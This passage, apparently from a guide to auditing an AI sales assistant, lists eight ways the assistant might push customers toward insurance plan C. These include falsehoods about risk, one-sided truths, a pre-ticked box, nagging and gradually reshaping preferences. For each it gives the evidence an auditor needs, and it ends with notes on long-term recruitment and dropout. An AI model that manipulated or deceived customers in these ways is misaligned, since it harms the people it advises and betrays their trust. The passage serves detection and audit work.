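| 2. Long form for A | Every plan shown, but fewer people choosing A | A record of who started the form and gave up |
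| 3. True fact about the clinic | More people choosing C, with no fall in fit | Conversations with people whose clinic C doesn't cover |
| 4. Falsehood about risk | More people choosing C, with worse fit | A fact-check of the conversations |
| 5. One-sided truths | The same as for the falsehood | A list of the facts left out |
| 6. C ticked in advance | The same again | A version with the box unticked |
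| 7. Nagging | Little or nothing in a single session | Several weeks of use |
| 8. Changed preferences | Nothing in a single session | Answers from before the first use, and months of use |

The measures would detect the first six acts if their effects were large enough, but without further evidence they would identify only the first. An auditor who watched only C's share would miss the long form, because many of the people it puts off will buy B.

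If the auditor starts too late, Act 8 will look like good advice. Customers who have used the assistant for a year will say they care most about a low monthly price, and C will suit their answers perfectly. The auditor therefore has to recruit people before they first use the assistant and follow them for months. If a third of them drop out, each group needs 435 people at the start to have 290 left. People who delete the app because it nags them will be among the first to drop out, so the auditor should still try to find out which plan they bought and count them in their original group.
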